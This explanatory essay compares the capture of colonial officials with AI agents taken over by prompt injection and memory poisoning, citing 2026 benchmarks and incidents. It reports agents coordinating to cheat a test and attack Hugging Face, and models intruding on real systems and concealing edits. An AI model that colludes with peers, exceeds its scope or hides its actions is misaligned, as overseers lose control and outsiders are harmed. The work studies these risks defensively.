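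Ochterlony's two dates are forty years apart and probably unrelated. The Governor-General cancelled his orders in 1825 and Ochterlony resigned, but in January 1826 the Company's army stormed Bharatpur on behalf of the same child his orders had supported. He had acted without permission, but it is hard to argue that he acted for anyone other than the Company.

These gaps are rough. An unrecorded earlier favour would shorten them, and an unrecorded earlier tie would lengthen them. All three men also had long careers that left many records, whereas a clerk who began favouring his banian in his first month and died of fever in his second year would not appear in any table.

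### Why it took so long

Each step in winning over an official depended on the one before. A broker had to lend money before he could ask for anything in return, and he had to wait, perhaps a year, for a cargo to come home before he knew whether the Englishman was worth lending to. A family had to agree to a marriage before the son-in-law owed it anything. The official had to reach a post where his favours were worth having. Benfield's loans would have been a private matter if the directors had never taken an interest in Tanjore.

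Either side could also refuse at any step. Khair-un-Nissa's grandfather opposed her match, and a Resident could dismiss a munshi. Suppose a local merchant needs an official to accept five things in turn, from a first loan to a first improper favour, with even odds at each step. If each answer is independent of the last, the merchant succeeds about 3% of the time. His real chances would be better, because an official who has taken the loan is more likely to agree to the favour. But an official still had several chances to stop, with months between them in which he could think or be posted elsewhere.

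### Attack success rates in late 2026

A hidden instruction can work within minutes of an AI agent's reading it, so researchers count attempts instead of days.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, published a comparison of current models in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models came close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means a firm can download it and run it on its own computers. Such models were generally easier to manipulate.

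Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings. It developed some of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but the partnership does not seem to have helped Nvidia on prompt injection, where its model came last.

Developers publish figures too. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol's resistance to instructions planted in outside content. The score implies a failure rate of about 2.9%, which is hard to compare with Gray Swan's results without knowing how many attempts it covers. Anthropic's reported failure rate for Claude Opus 5, released in July, is lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model in Anthropic's own browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, that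 result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%.

A low rate may also mean that the attacks were weak. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find stronger attacks. PromptArmor, a security firm that sells protection against such attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, and says that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% for the same model contradicts that last claim, unless PromptArmor wrote it before the tracker came out. Still, a rate near zero depends as much on who was attacking as on the model.

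### What a hundred readings do

Suppose each hostile document captures the agent that reads it with probability *p*. The agent gets past one such document with probability 1 − *p*. If the readings are independent, it gets past *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one capture is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each hostile document has a 1% chance (*p*) of capturing an agent, the chance that the agent has been captured is just under 10% after ten hostile documents and about 63% after 100. If *p* is 0.2%, the chance is about 18% after 100 and reaches 50% after roughly 350. Because *n* counts only hostile documents, the total number of pages read can be much larger. If one page in ten thousand is hostile, an agent must read about a million pages to encounter 100 hostile ones. One assistant might take years to read that many, but a large company's agents could together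 do so quickly.

The formula can be checked against several Claude models whose rates for both single and repeated attempts have been published. The figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 come from TechFeed, those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The last column shows the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

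| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

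The formula's prediction is too high every time, and much too high for the older models, probably because an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose every attack works on two of 100 tasks and no attack works on the other 98. The attacker succeeds on 2% of the tasks whether it tries each one once or a hundred times, but the formula predicts 87% after a hundred tries. Any mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the true rate lower than the formula predicts, as long as the attacker only repeats its attempts.

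An attacker who learns from failure, as the researcher behind Ash's constitution did, can raise the risk because his tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than his first. A firm can lower it by blocking a source after the first strange request. The formula is more useful as a warning that a small rate per document adds up over many documents than as a forecast for any particular agent.

### Coding and browsing

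The success rate of attempts to capture Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varies widely with the type of work. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

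A coding agent in a test like this sees a limited set of files and has a few tools, while a browsing agent encounters adverts, comments and pop-ups that strangers wrote. The browsing agent can also do more, and Anthropic points out that an attacker could exploit its ability to visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Ordinary web pages also contain many legitimate instructions. An agent booking a train has to follow instructions to enter a date and press continue, so a hostile request on the same page looks less out of place than it would in a program.

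The gap can change. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Of all the attacks, 8.0% worked on the model alone and 1.4% worked with improved safeguards. These figures can't be compared with the 63% in the table, which counts a target as lost if any of 100 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 5 reports that the model's largest safety gains were in resistance to prompt injection, in both coding and browsing. Coding agents can also be easy targets outside a constrained test, as Cline's issue handler was.

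### AgentCanary

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several routes into an agent under the same conditions. The researchers, from the payments company Ant Group and three Chinese universities, tested twelve models from early 2026. They gave each model real tools inside sealed containers, with prepared inboxes, web pages and bank accounts. They wrote 496 basic tasks and counted an outcome as unsafe if the agent's actions did substantial harm, regardless of its reply.

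Hostile instructions in outside content, such as emails and web pages, led to unsafe outcomes in 9% of tasks on average, though the rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1% or below. The average was 42% when the agent's persistent memory already contained harmful rules, and 62% when the agent used a poisoned tool with the harmful part in its code. Resisting hostile outside content apparently doesn't ensure that an agent will resist harmful rules in its memory, since GPT-5.4 caused harm in 38.5% of the memory tasks.

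The higher figures leave out part of the attacker's work, because those tests began with the memory or tool already compromised. An estimate of the risk to a clean agent would multiply 42% by the chance of getting the harmful rule into its memory, which could be small. A better comparison with the colonial cases is a set of 77 attacks carried out over several sessions, in which early requests planted something that later, innocent-looking requests set off. These attacks produced unsafe outcomes 51% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 74% for GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model. In these tests the attacker was the person giving the agent its requests, so he had access that someone writing a web page lacks.

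Attacks like these can also make capture slow. Chu describes harmful text that enters an agent's memory during a routine search and affects an unrelated session weeks later. The agent reads the text in seconds, but its first act against its principal comes much later, as it did with Benfield's loans. Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions. AgentCanary has begun to test such attacks.

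Small changes to an attack made a large difference. The unsafe rate for one Qwen model rose from 0.6% to 24.9% when Li and colleagues presented the same planted request as a priority instead of telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The software around the model also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall security score was 59 out of 100 in one agent framework and 44 in another.

The rankings should be read with care because Claude Opus 4.6 scored every result and also came first. The researchers say they chose it as the judge after a small trial in which its scores agreed best with people's. Ant Group also has close ties to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, one of which came second. The tests included some tasks with no attacker, only vague or risky requests, and the models still caused harm in 20% to 62% of them. So an unsafe outcome in the other tests doesn't necessarily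 mean that somebody had captured the agent.

### How officials recruited one another

Capture spread among officials one person at a time. The nawab built up support on the Madras council through years of separate loans, each with its own lender, terms and security. By August 1776 a majority of the council sided with Benfield, one of his creditors, and they had the governor, Lord Pigot, arrested for carrying out the directors' order on Tanjore. Several of them were also creditors of the nawab.

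An inducement that worked on one official could fail on the next. High interest appealed to a man with savings and a wish to retire, but not to a colleague with nothing to lend. A cousin in another port could pass on an introduction, as in the family networks Veevers describes, but he still had to decide whether the favour was worth the risk to his own post. But once the ties existed, they held the group together. Every creditor on the council had a reason to protect the others' claims, because an order that cancelled one loan could cancel them all.

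### One page, many readers

Li and colleagues point out that an attacker need only alter a shared web page once, after which every agent that visits it may encounter the same instruction. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) describes how a planted instruction can also reach agents that never open the page, through the first agent's summary, the data it extracts or the subtasks it hands on. If the instruction reaches a knowledge base that several agents share, one entry can influence many later tasks. The paper surveys possible routes but does not measure how often an instruction survives them, and a summary may well leave it out.

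Capture spreads unevenly among agents that run on the same model. Suppose a thousand such agents read the same hostile page, and the average chance of capture is 1%. If their reactions were independent, about ten would be captured, and rarely more than twenty. If they all reacted alike, 99 such pages in 100 would capture none of them and the other one would capture all thousand. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous, particularly since an attacker may be able to test pages on the same model beforehand and publish only the one that works.

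Real agents fall in between. They may have different instructions, memories and tools, and the same model can respond differently to the same text. Ash was involved in more of the worst cases than the other agents on the same Kimi model, whereas both copies of Claude in Anthropic's shop were lenient with customers.

No colonial ruler had an equivalent of the hundredth page. The nearest thing was probably low pay, which made a whole generation of clerks open to the same kind of offer, but somebody still had to approach each clerk separately.

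### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

AI agents can also recruit one another, and in July 2026 they did so faster than any family of merchants could have. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which tests what AI models can do, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

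OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and found that a shared store of software packages let them see one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted clues about how the test would be scored.

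Agents on the board gave one another work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received jobs that could be traced back to it. Others recruited agents that had little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they also expressed a general willingness to help "peers".

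In METR's account, the requests came from other agents in the same test, which OpenAI had launched itself, so no outside party had captured these agents. This was closer to Company servants covering up for each other than to Benfield's dependence on the nawab. It is still relevant to local capture, because METR thinks the agents may have taken their peers' requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. An outsider who could post on such a board might have received the same help, although METR did not test this.

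It is also unclear how much of the spread came from agents influencing one another. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Many had the same problem and looked for a solution in the same place, so some would have found the board without encouragement. They often understood one another's cryptic messages at once. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models doing similar work.

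METR's own evidence has a weakness of this kind. Three people could not read all the material, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents on the board, analyse most of it. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of the agents' motives. Even on those counts, the 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

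## How soon does the home government or the user find out?

A principal can respond to capture only after learning of it. With colonial officials, the principal usually heard about the attachment before any misconduct, because colleagues could see an official's clothes, house, companion and children but not a private loan, a share in somebody's cargo or a slanted report. The visible signs were unreliable evidence of misconduct, since an official could show all of them and never act against his employer, while another could dress like a London clerk and sell favours to his broker.

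### Signs of attachment

Even a fairly good sign of capture raises mostly false alarms if many loyal people show it too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 officials secretly serve a local party, and that 40 of those 50 keep a local household, as do 285 of the 950 loyal officials. These numbers are invented, though the total of 325 households roughly matches the one in three that Dalrymple found in Bengal wills of the early 1780s. Only about one in eight of those 325 men is captured. A governor-general who dismissed all 325 would lose 285 loyal men and leave ten captured ones in their posts.

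The alarm that led to Wellesley's inquiry into Kirkpatrick was partly false in this way, since he did have the relationship but probably wasn't disloyal. Spending was just as hard to interpret. *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts* lists ceremony and conspicuous consumption among the period's recurring controversies. Officials in Calcutta could not have told from the bills whether a Resident with elephants and a large retinue was impressing the court on the Company's behalf or living like a nobleman at its expense.

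Judging by the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, suspicion of an Indian officer posted to his home state would have been justified only in the more corrupt states.

### Rivals, complainants and letters

An official's colleagues were best placed to report him because they knew what his work should look like. But they also wanted his job or belonged to another faction, as Van Reede did when he investigated the Dutch in Bengal. Local people knew more about the private deals because they had paid for them, but complaining could be dangerous.

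In March 1775 Nandakumar, a Bengali official who had fallen out with Warren Hastings, accused him of taking bribes worth about 350,000 rupees. Philip Francis, Hastings's chief opponent on the governing council, presented the accusation. Nandakumar supported it with a letter he attributed to Munni Begum, Mir Jafar's widow, which Hastings's side called a forgery. The council's majority declared that Hastings had taken the money. Within weeks Nandakumar was arrested over an older, unrelated forgery, and he was hanged that August. Historians still argue about whether Hastings was involved in the prosecution. The hanging would have discouraged other Bengalis from reporting misconduct.

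The case involved a rival official, a local complainant and a leaked letter, but the directors in London still could not be sure what had happened. The news also reached them about half a year late, as all their news from Bengal did.

Newspapers later offered another way to find out. Wilkinson's *Pernicious Publicity* describes army officers as keen readers of the early Calcutta press and contributors to it. An officer who wrote to an editor could tell readers what his superiors had left out of their letters, though he might also have a grudge.

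Most of what directors knew came from official correspondence. Fassotte (2022), in *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography*, examined Dutch company letters from 1647 to 1650 between Surat, the Asian headquarters at Batavia, and Amsterdam. The company put a lot of effort into information that helped it trade. Fassotte found much less sign that the letters helped it control its servants, who reported what suited them where they could. Amsterdam was also two steps away from Surat, since the men at Batavia supervised it, and they had their own interests and wrote their own reports to the Netherlands.

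### Disputed news at the Residencies

A Resident was often unsure of the news he sent his superiors about the court where he served. Wilkinson (2023), in *Negotiating the Disinformation Order*, uses the Residents' papers to argue that they had less trouble collecting intelligence than deciding what to do with it. They developed elaborate ways to spot forged letters and to control how people at court wrote and delivered genuine ones. They distrusted rumour as idle gossip or lies spread by their enemies, but sometimes they had to answer it, especially when stories of Company brutality were going round the streets.

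An intercepted letter was weak evidence against a Resident, because anyone who wanted him gone could forge one, and a guilty Resident could claim that a real one was forged.

A Resident's own reports were not much more reliable. Wilkinson found that Residents sometimes misrepresented what they were doing to shore up their authority, which is a different motive from serving the local ruler. A Resident might hide a failed negotiation out of embarrassment, and superiors who noticed the gap could easily suspect something worse. Residents also depended on open communication with Calcutta, which frequently left their letters unanswered. When a Governor-General did not reply, he lost one of his few chances to question what a Resident was doing.

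### The residencia and the visita

The Spanish crown routinely reviewed officials' conduct when they left a post, in a process called the *residencia*. According to Burkholder's *Residencia*, a specially appointed judge posted notice of when and where he would hear accusations. He gathered the evidence, heard the official's defence, pronounced sentence, and sent the papers to the local audiencia or, for senior officials, to the Council of the Indies in Spain. Penalties included fines, loss of property, prison and a ban from royal service. Officials usually appealed, and few suffered the full sentence.

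Even if everything worked, the timetable could leave misconduct undetected for years. A provincial governor who began cheating in his first month had almost five years before his review. An audiencia judge might have decades. Jiménez Jiménez explains in *Una herramienta inútil* (2015) that judges normally faced a residencia when they moved to another court, so a judge who stayed in Lima until he died was reviewed after his death, when only his heirs could suffer for it.

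The judge who reviewed a governor was often his successor. The successor could let the old governor off for a payment, and he had a reason to be lenient, since he might want to make money in the same ways and would face a review himself. In 1621 the crown attorney Enríquez compared this to sending a disciple to settle with his master. He thought outside lawyers were no better, because they soon agreed on a price too. From 1678 the crown filled all of Peru's governorships from Madrid, which separated the reviewer's job from the governor's. But a reviewer who would not get the post had less reason to accept the work. By 1698 the Cuzco district had 55 reviews outstanding, and nobody had opened one there since at least 1681.

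Jiménez Jiménez follows the reviews of three Lima judges. One of them, Pedro García de Ovalle, had broken the rule on local marriages in 1670 by marrying a woman from Cuzco, the daughter of a prominent general. At his review in 1681, witnesses described him as poor and honest. One had bought him table linen he couldn't afford, and García de Ovalle had sent it back twice. He had also refused blessed bread rolls from a religious brotherhood. A court clerk recalled asking the judge's wife to put in a word for a friend, and she replied that her husband had told her not to discuss lawsuits.

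The reviewer cleared him. Jiménez Jiménez is suspicious of the wife's answer and thinks the judge probably gave her that order because information had already passed through her, but an honest judge might equally have given it. The marriage broke the law, but nothing in the testimony shows that it changed a verdict, so this looks more like a false alarm than a missed case.

Juan de Peñalosa is a better example of a missed case. He had obtained the governorship of a province as a dowry for his daughter, who married his own brother-in-law. Officials in Madrid had evidently heard something about him, because in 1680 they ordered a special review of his time as crown attorney and supplied 33 questions; the other two judges' reviews had nine. The witnesses, who included a fellow judge and several city officials, did not answer until 1685, and they all praised him. The reviewer called him "good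 and clean", but Jiménez Jiménez says other sources show he took bribes.

Álvaro de Ybarra, who was born in Lima and had been the most powerful man in Peru, died in 1675. His review came four years later. Witnesses swore that he had no business interests or property, which was untrue. Jiménez Jiménez thinks many kept quiet because they were still afraid of Ybarra's friends.

So the residencia returned the same verdict on a judge who may have been honest and on one who was not. Jiménez Jiménez chose these cases as examples of failure, so they don't show how often reviews failed elsewhere. He also accepts that the prospect of a review made officials somewhat more careful. But reviews could also be unfair to the official. The duke of la Palata, a viceroy of Peru in the 1680s, complained that a hostile reviewer could use slanderous witnesses. Burkholder adds that the crown's laws for America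 often contradicted one another, so every official had broken some of them. A reviewer who wanted to could therefore find an offence whether or not the official had been disloyal.

The crown could also order a *visita*, an inspection of officials who were still in office. A specific visita dealt with one official or a small district, and a general one with a whole audiencia district or viceroyalty. The inspector for a general visita came from Spain and could question anyone he chose. *La visita a la Audiencia de Lima* describes one who examined the Lima audiencia between 1560 and 1563 and brought 72 charges against its judges, accusing them of practically everything their office forbade. The judges denied the charges. An outsider evidently found more to report than a colleague did, although a charge does not prove an offence. Burkholder's *Visita, Visitador* says the crown ordered few general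 visitas because they were so expensive, and few, if any, clearly succeeded.

### An agent that shows no signs

An AI agent that has followed a stranger's instructions shows no outward sign comparable to an official's change of dress or residence. The bookkeeper in the earlier example got the accurate summary she had asked for, and a colleague watching her screen would have noticed nothing wrong. There was also no earlier period of attachment that might have worried someone.

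A firm can know far more about an agent's working day than the directors ever knew about an official's. No empire could record what a banian said to a clerk over dinner, but the software that runs an agent's tools can record and timestamp all the text that goes into the model and every action the model requests.

The log shows what the agent sent to an outside tool and what came back, but not what the tool's owner did with the data. The log is reliable only if the agent can't change it, and a person still has to find one odd request among thousands of ordinary ones.

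### A competition in hidden attacks

Most users read only the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that tested whether attackers could get an agent to do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of that answer. Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes and support from several AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute.

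The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 in which it worked on software, and 8 in which it operated a computer screen. Each gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one part of the material the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In one, the user asked for a summary of urgent messages, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out, so that the user would see a tidy list and miss the deadline.

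An attack normally had to pass two checks. A program looked for the harmful action in the agent's tool requests. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on whether it hid the attack and, in some scenarios, on whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. Every score had to be above 7.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked most often on agents using tools (4.8%), followed by those operating a screen (3.1%) and those writing software (2.5%).

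Attacks were often hard to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the second check in about 53% of those. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer passed only 24% of the time. The answers that failed either contained some clue to the attack or missed another criterion. These shares may not match what users would see, because participants read each answer before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging.

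Dziemian and colleagues treat the overall rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages few real attackers would have. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off their extra filters. But participants got only one turn of the agent's work and could not build on its reply. In seven scenarios, the only check was for the harmful action, so some successes may not have been hidden. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its model did best, but participants did not know which model they were attacking. All 13 models are now at least one generation old.

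The competition tested concealment from the user's screen, but the harmful requests remained in the record of tool use. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for users to inspect effectively. That seems right for a person who asked an agent to check their email because they had too much to read.

### Logs that nobody had read

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and that the earliest incidents dated from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.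 Claude reached real companies and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

This is evidence about how long detection takes, not about capture by inputs, because the models were pursuing the task Anthropic had set and no outsider had turned them against the company.

The logs contained plain warnings. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was not. The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour before the public registry's security software removed it. Anyone who read those passages in April or May would probably have stopped the tests.

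Nobody looked until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic, which now knew what to search for, began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring them live would have helped.

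One person spending ten minutes on each run would have needed nearly twelve years of full-time work, so Anthropic presumably used software to find the suspicious ones. Software raises false alarms too. The three incidents involved six runs, and a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have produced about 1,400 false alarms to check. This is the same problem as with the 325 households, except that a smaller share of the flagged cases would be real.

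At first Anthropic could reach only two of the victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. By contrast, a Peruvian villager whose governor had forced him to buy a mule at twice its price knew at once that he had been wronged, even if he was afraid to complain.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident soon afterwards, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Across 122 runs of a security test, agents took 19 actions outside its intended scope. One agent, running on Mythos 5, pressed a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute had no live monitoring designed for the test and noticed the incident through general monitoring of its network. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the recent incidents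 had different causes but the same failing: "they weren't being monitored."

Detection can be much faster when someone is watching for a specific thing. StepSecurity flagged the altered version of Cline 14 minutes after its release, although the suspected break-in behind it had happened almost three weeks earlier.

### Acts before anyone notices

A short delay can still be too long if the agent works quickly. If an official or AI agent acts against its principal at a steady rate *r*, and the principal finds out after a delay *d*, the number of harmful acts by then is

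*N* = *r* × *d*

If an official does one improper favour a week and the home government finds out after two years, the official has done about 104. An AI agent that makes one improper change every ten seconds makes 360 an hour, or 2,880 by the time its user finds out at the end of an eight-hour working day. The user notices roughly 2,000 times sooner than the home government but has nearly 28 times as many acts to deal with. The user would have to find out within a little over 17 minutes to keep the total to 104.

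Regular checks limit the delay. If someone reads the log every hour and never misses anything, and the capture is equally likely to begin at any moment, the average delay is half an hour. The agent can make 180 changes in that time on average, and 360 at most. On the same assumptions, a perfect residencia at the end of a five-year term would catch a governor after two and a half years on average, which is enough time for 130 favours at one a week.

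The number of acts doesn't measure the harm. One treaty that gives away a province can do more harm than 2,880 altered supplier records, and so can one payment by an AI agent. Many captures also consist of a single act. Ash sent the 124 email records in one reply, so an hourly check would have found the problem only after they were sent.

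## Can a captured official or AI agent be recovered, and the damage undone?

Home governments could usually remove a captured official once they knew about him, but his loans, his relatives and most of his money stayed where they were. An AI agent is easier to restore, because closing its session is often enough. But the harm it did beforehand may be just as permanent, and the page that captured it is still accessible in the next session.

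### Dismissal and reinstatement

A governor-general could suspend an official without waiting for London. In 1805 an informer accused James Barton, who collected the land revenue at Benares, of taking a bribe for a government post, and the governor-general removed him as soon as the charge arrived. The case took another five years. *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (Choi, 2016), an honours thesis based on the Company's letters, describes how it ended. The directors dropped the criminal charges because the evidence implicated only Barton's Indian officers, who had cleared him. They still upheld his dismissal because he had at least neglected his duty. Barton complained that a suspension would ruin a collector's reputation even if he got his post back.

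Dismissal probably worked better as a deterrent than as a remedy. Hejeebu found that servants kept to their contracts because a dismissed man also lost the private trade he carried on with Company resources. According to Choi, Hejeebu examined 561 surviving contracts from 1740 to 1813, and her work with Pablo Casas-Arce found dismissal rates as high as 8.8% in Bengal between 1700 and 1774. Dismissals were most frequent in the most senior posts, so the threat was real even for powerful men. But it worked only on someone who still expected to earn more by staying, and a man who had already made his fortune had less to lose. Hejeebu's evidence also concerns private trade, which the Company partly allowed, so it is less informative about bribery or outright theft.

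A reinstated official could cause the same problem again. The directors recalled Paul Benfield, the moneylender whose claims had set the Madras council against its governor, but later took him back into the service. When he returned to Madras in 1781, the nawab of Arcot still owed him money, so he had the same reasons as before to put the nawab's debts ahead of his orders. By 1810 the law forbade the Company to restore anyone dismissed for misbehaviour, but Choi notes that officials the Company judged only partly to blame sometimes got their posts back anyway.

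### Lawsuits and repayment

When news of Lord Pigot's arrest at Madras reached London, the directors ordered him restored as governor, but he died in May 1777, still a prisoner, before the order arrived. A London court later convicted four of the councillors responsible and fined them £1,000 each, a tiny sum compared with Benfield's claims on Tanjore.

Choi's cases give a better idea of how much money the Company could recover. Most concern officials who stole or let their clerks steal, so they are poor evidence about local capture. But a captured official's money would have been no easier to find. Rous Peter, the collector at Madura in south India, left a written confession of embezzlement when he died. The directors' letter mentions transactions as high as 15,700 rupees and a total recovery of 10,700 from the people involved. The directors ordered further inquiries although Peter was dead.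 Captain Clayton, an army paymaster at Benares, had given his clerks control of the treasury and the accounts. In 1840 the directors ended his military career and told him to repay 13,486 rupees, which took until 1849.

Other losses were harder to trace. E.R. Hargraves, a collector in the Madras presidency, took bribes or extorted money in at least 744 cases over seventeen years. Refunding those payments would have meant finding hundreds of people and working out how much each had paid, and Choi does not report that anyone tried.

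Giving money back could even make matters worse. In the 1840s the Company investigated the head clerk of its Residency at Baroda, in western India, for taking bribes from local chiefs. Some of the chiefs later admitted that they had lied under oath, both because they were afraid of him and because he had repaid their bribes.

The historian H.V. Bowen doubted that the directors had the resolve to pursue offenders to the end. Choi disagrees, and the inquiries after Peter's death show that they sometimes persisted when they had little left to recover. But Choi worked from letters about cases the directors had taken up, and cases they quietly dropped would be much harder to find there. Choi also describes the findings as qualitative, so they don't show how often the Company persisted.

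### What the next official inherited

A recall order ended an official's authority in India, but it could not dissolve his marriage or cancel what a ruler owed him. The nawab's debts outlasted nearly everyone who had fought over them in 1776. In 1784 the British government decided that his revenues should repay his creditors, without first examining whether their claims were genuine. Edmund Burke attacked the decision in Parliament the following year and singled out Benfield. In 1801 the Company took over the government of the nawab's territory, so he could no longer influence officials by pledging them money, but his state also lost its independence.

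A new Resident usually had good reason to keep his predecessor's munshi, because a replacement would have had to rebuild the munshi's contacts at court. Cursetji Sait was at Poona for thirty years, under several Residents. A broker or secretary who had influenced one official could therefore begin influencing the next within days of the new official's arrival. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened.

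Replacing the Resident at Hyderabad changed little. Henry Russell had been James Kirkpatrick's assistant there and, in William Dalrymple's account, had an affair with Kirkpatrick's widow, Khair-un-Nissa, and then abandoned her. He became Resident in 1811 and supported a bank that lent to the Nizam's government at high interest. Its founder, William Palmer, was the son of an Indian noblewoman and the former Resident at Poona, also named William Palmer. In 1838, long after Russell had left, the directors ordered an inquiry into whether a Major Carleton at the Hyderabad Residency had known that the munshi who prepared its accounts was committing fraud. Each of these men dealt with a similar set of lenders, ministers and secretaries, and the Company could replace only its own officials.

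### What ending a session removes

An AI agent's general behaviour depends on its model's weights, the numbers set during training, which an ordinary session does not change. A hidden instruction works only while it is in the context window. When the session ends and the software discards that text, the next session starts with the same weights and clean instructions, so the user does not have to persuade the agent to abandon the hidden instruction.

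The longer hostile text stays in the context window, the more chances it has to work. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this on a standard set of test tasks. In tasks that took four steps, an instruction that arrived at the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time. The rate fell to 15.4% for instructions that arrived at the second step, 5.9% at the third and zero at the fourth. They attribute this to the model rereading the instruction before every later decision. Attacks at different steps did not necessarily involve the same tasks, so other differences between the tasks may also have affected the rates.

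A second experiment supports their explanation. Wen and colleagues had helper agents read the outside material and return only values in a fixed format. Each helper's context disappeared when it finished, so the main agent never saw the hostile text. With no other safeguard, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time.

Closing a session also does less harm than dismissing an official. The user loses the work in progress but doesn't have to wait for a replacement to sail from Portsmouth. If the alarm was false, the agent has no reputation to lose, unlike Barton.

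### When the agent has saved something

Resetting an agent fails if the next session loads what the last one saved. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, using a simulated email assistant and invented personal data. The attacker could only send the user an email. When the user asked the assistant to read the inbox, the email caused it to save a harmful instruction in its persistent memory. The assistant then worked normally until the user brought up a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, when it was meant to send the user's message to the attacker.

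The researchers put 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question. The table gives the attack success rate for each of the four kinds of memory they tried, all without safeguards.

| What the assistant kept | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0% |
| A list of facts about the user | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracted from conversations | 80% | 85% |
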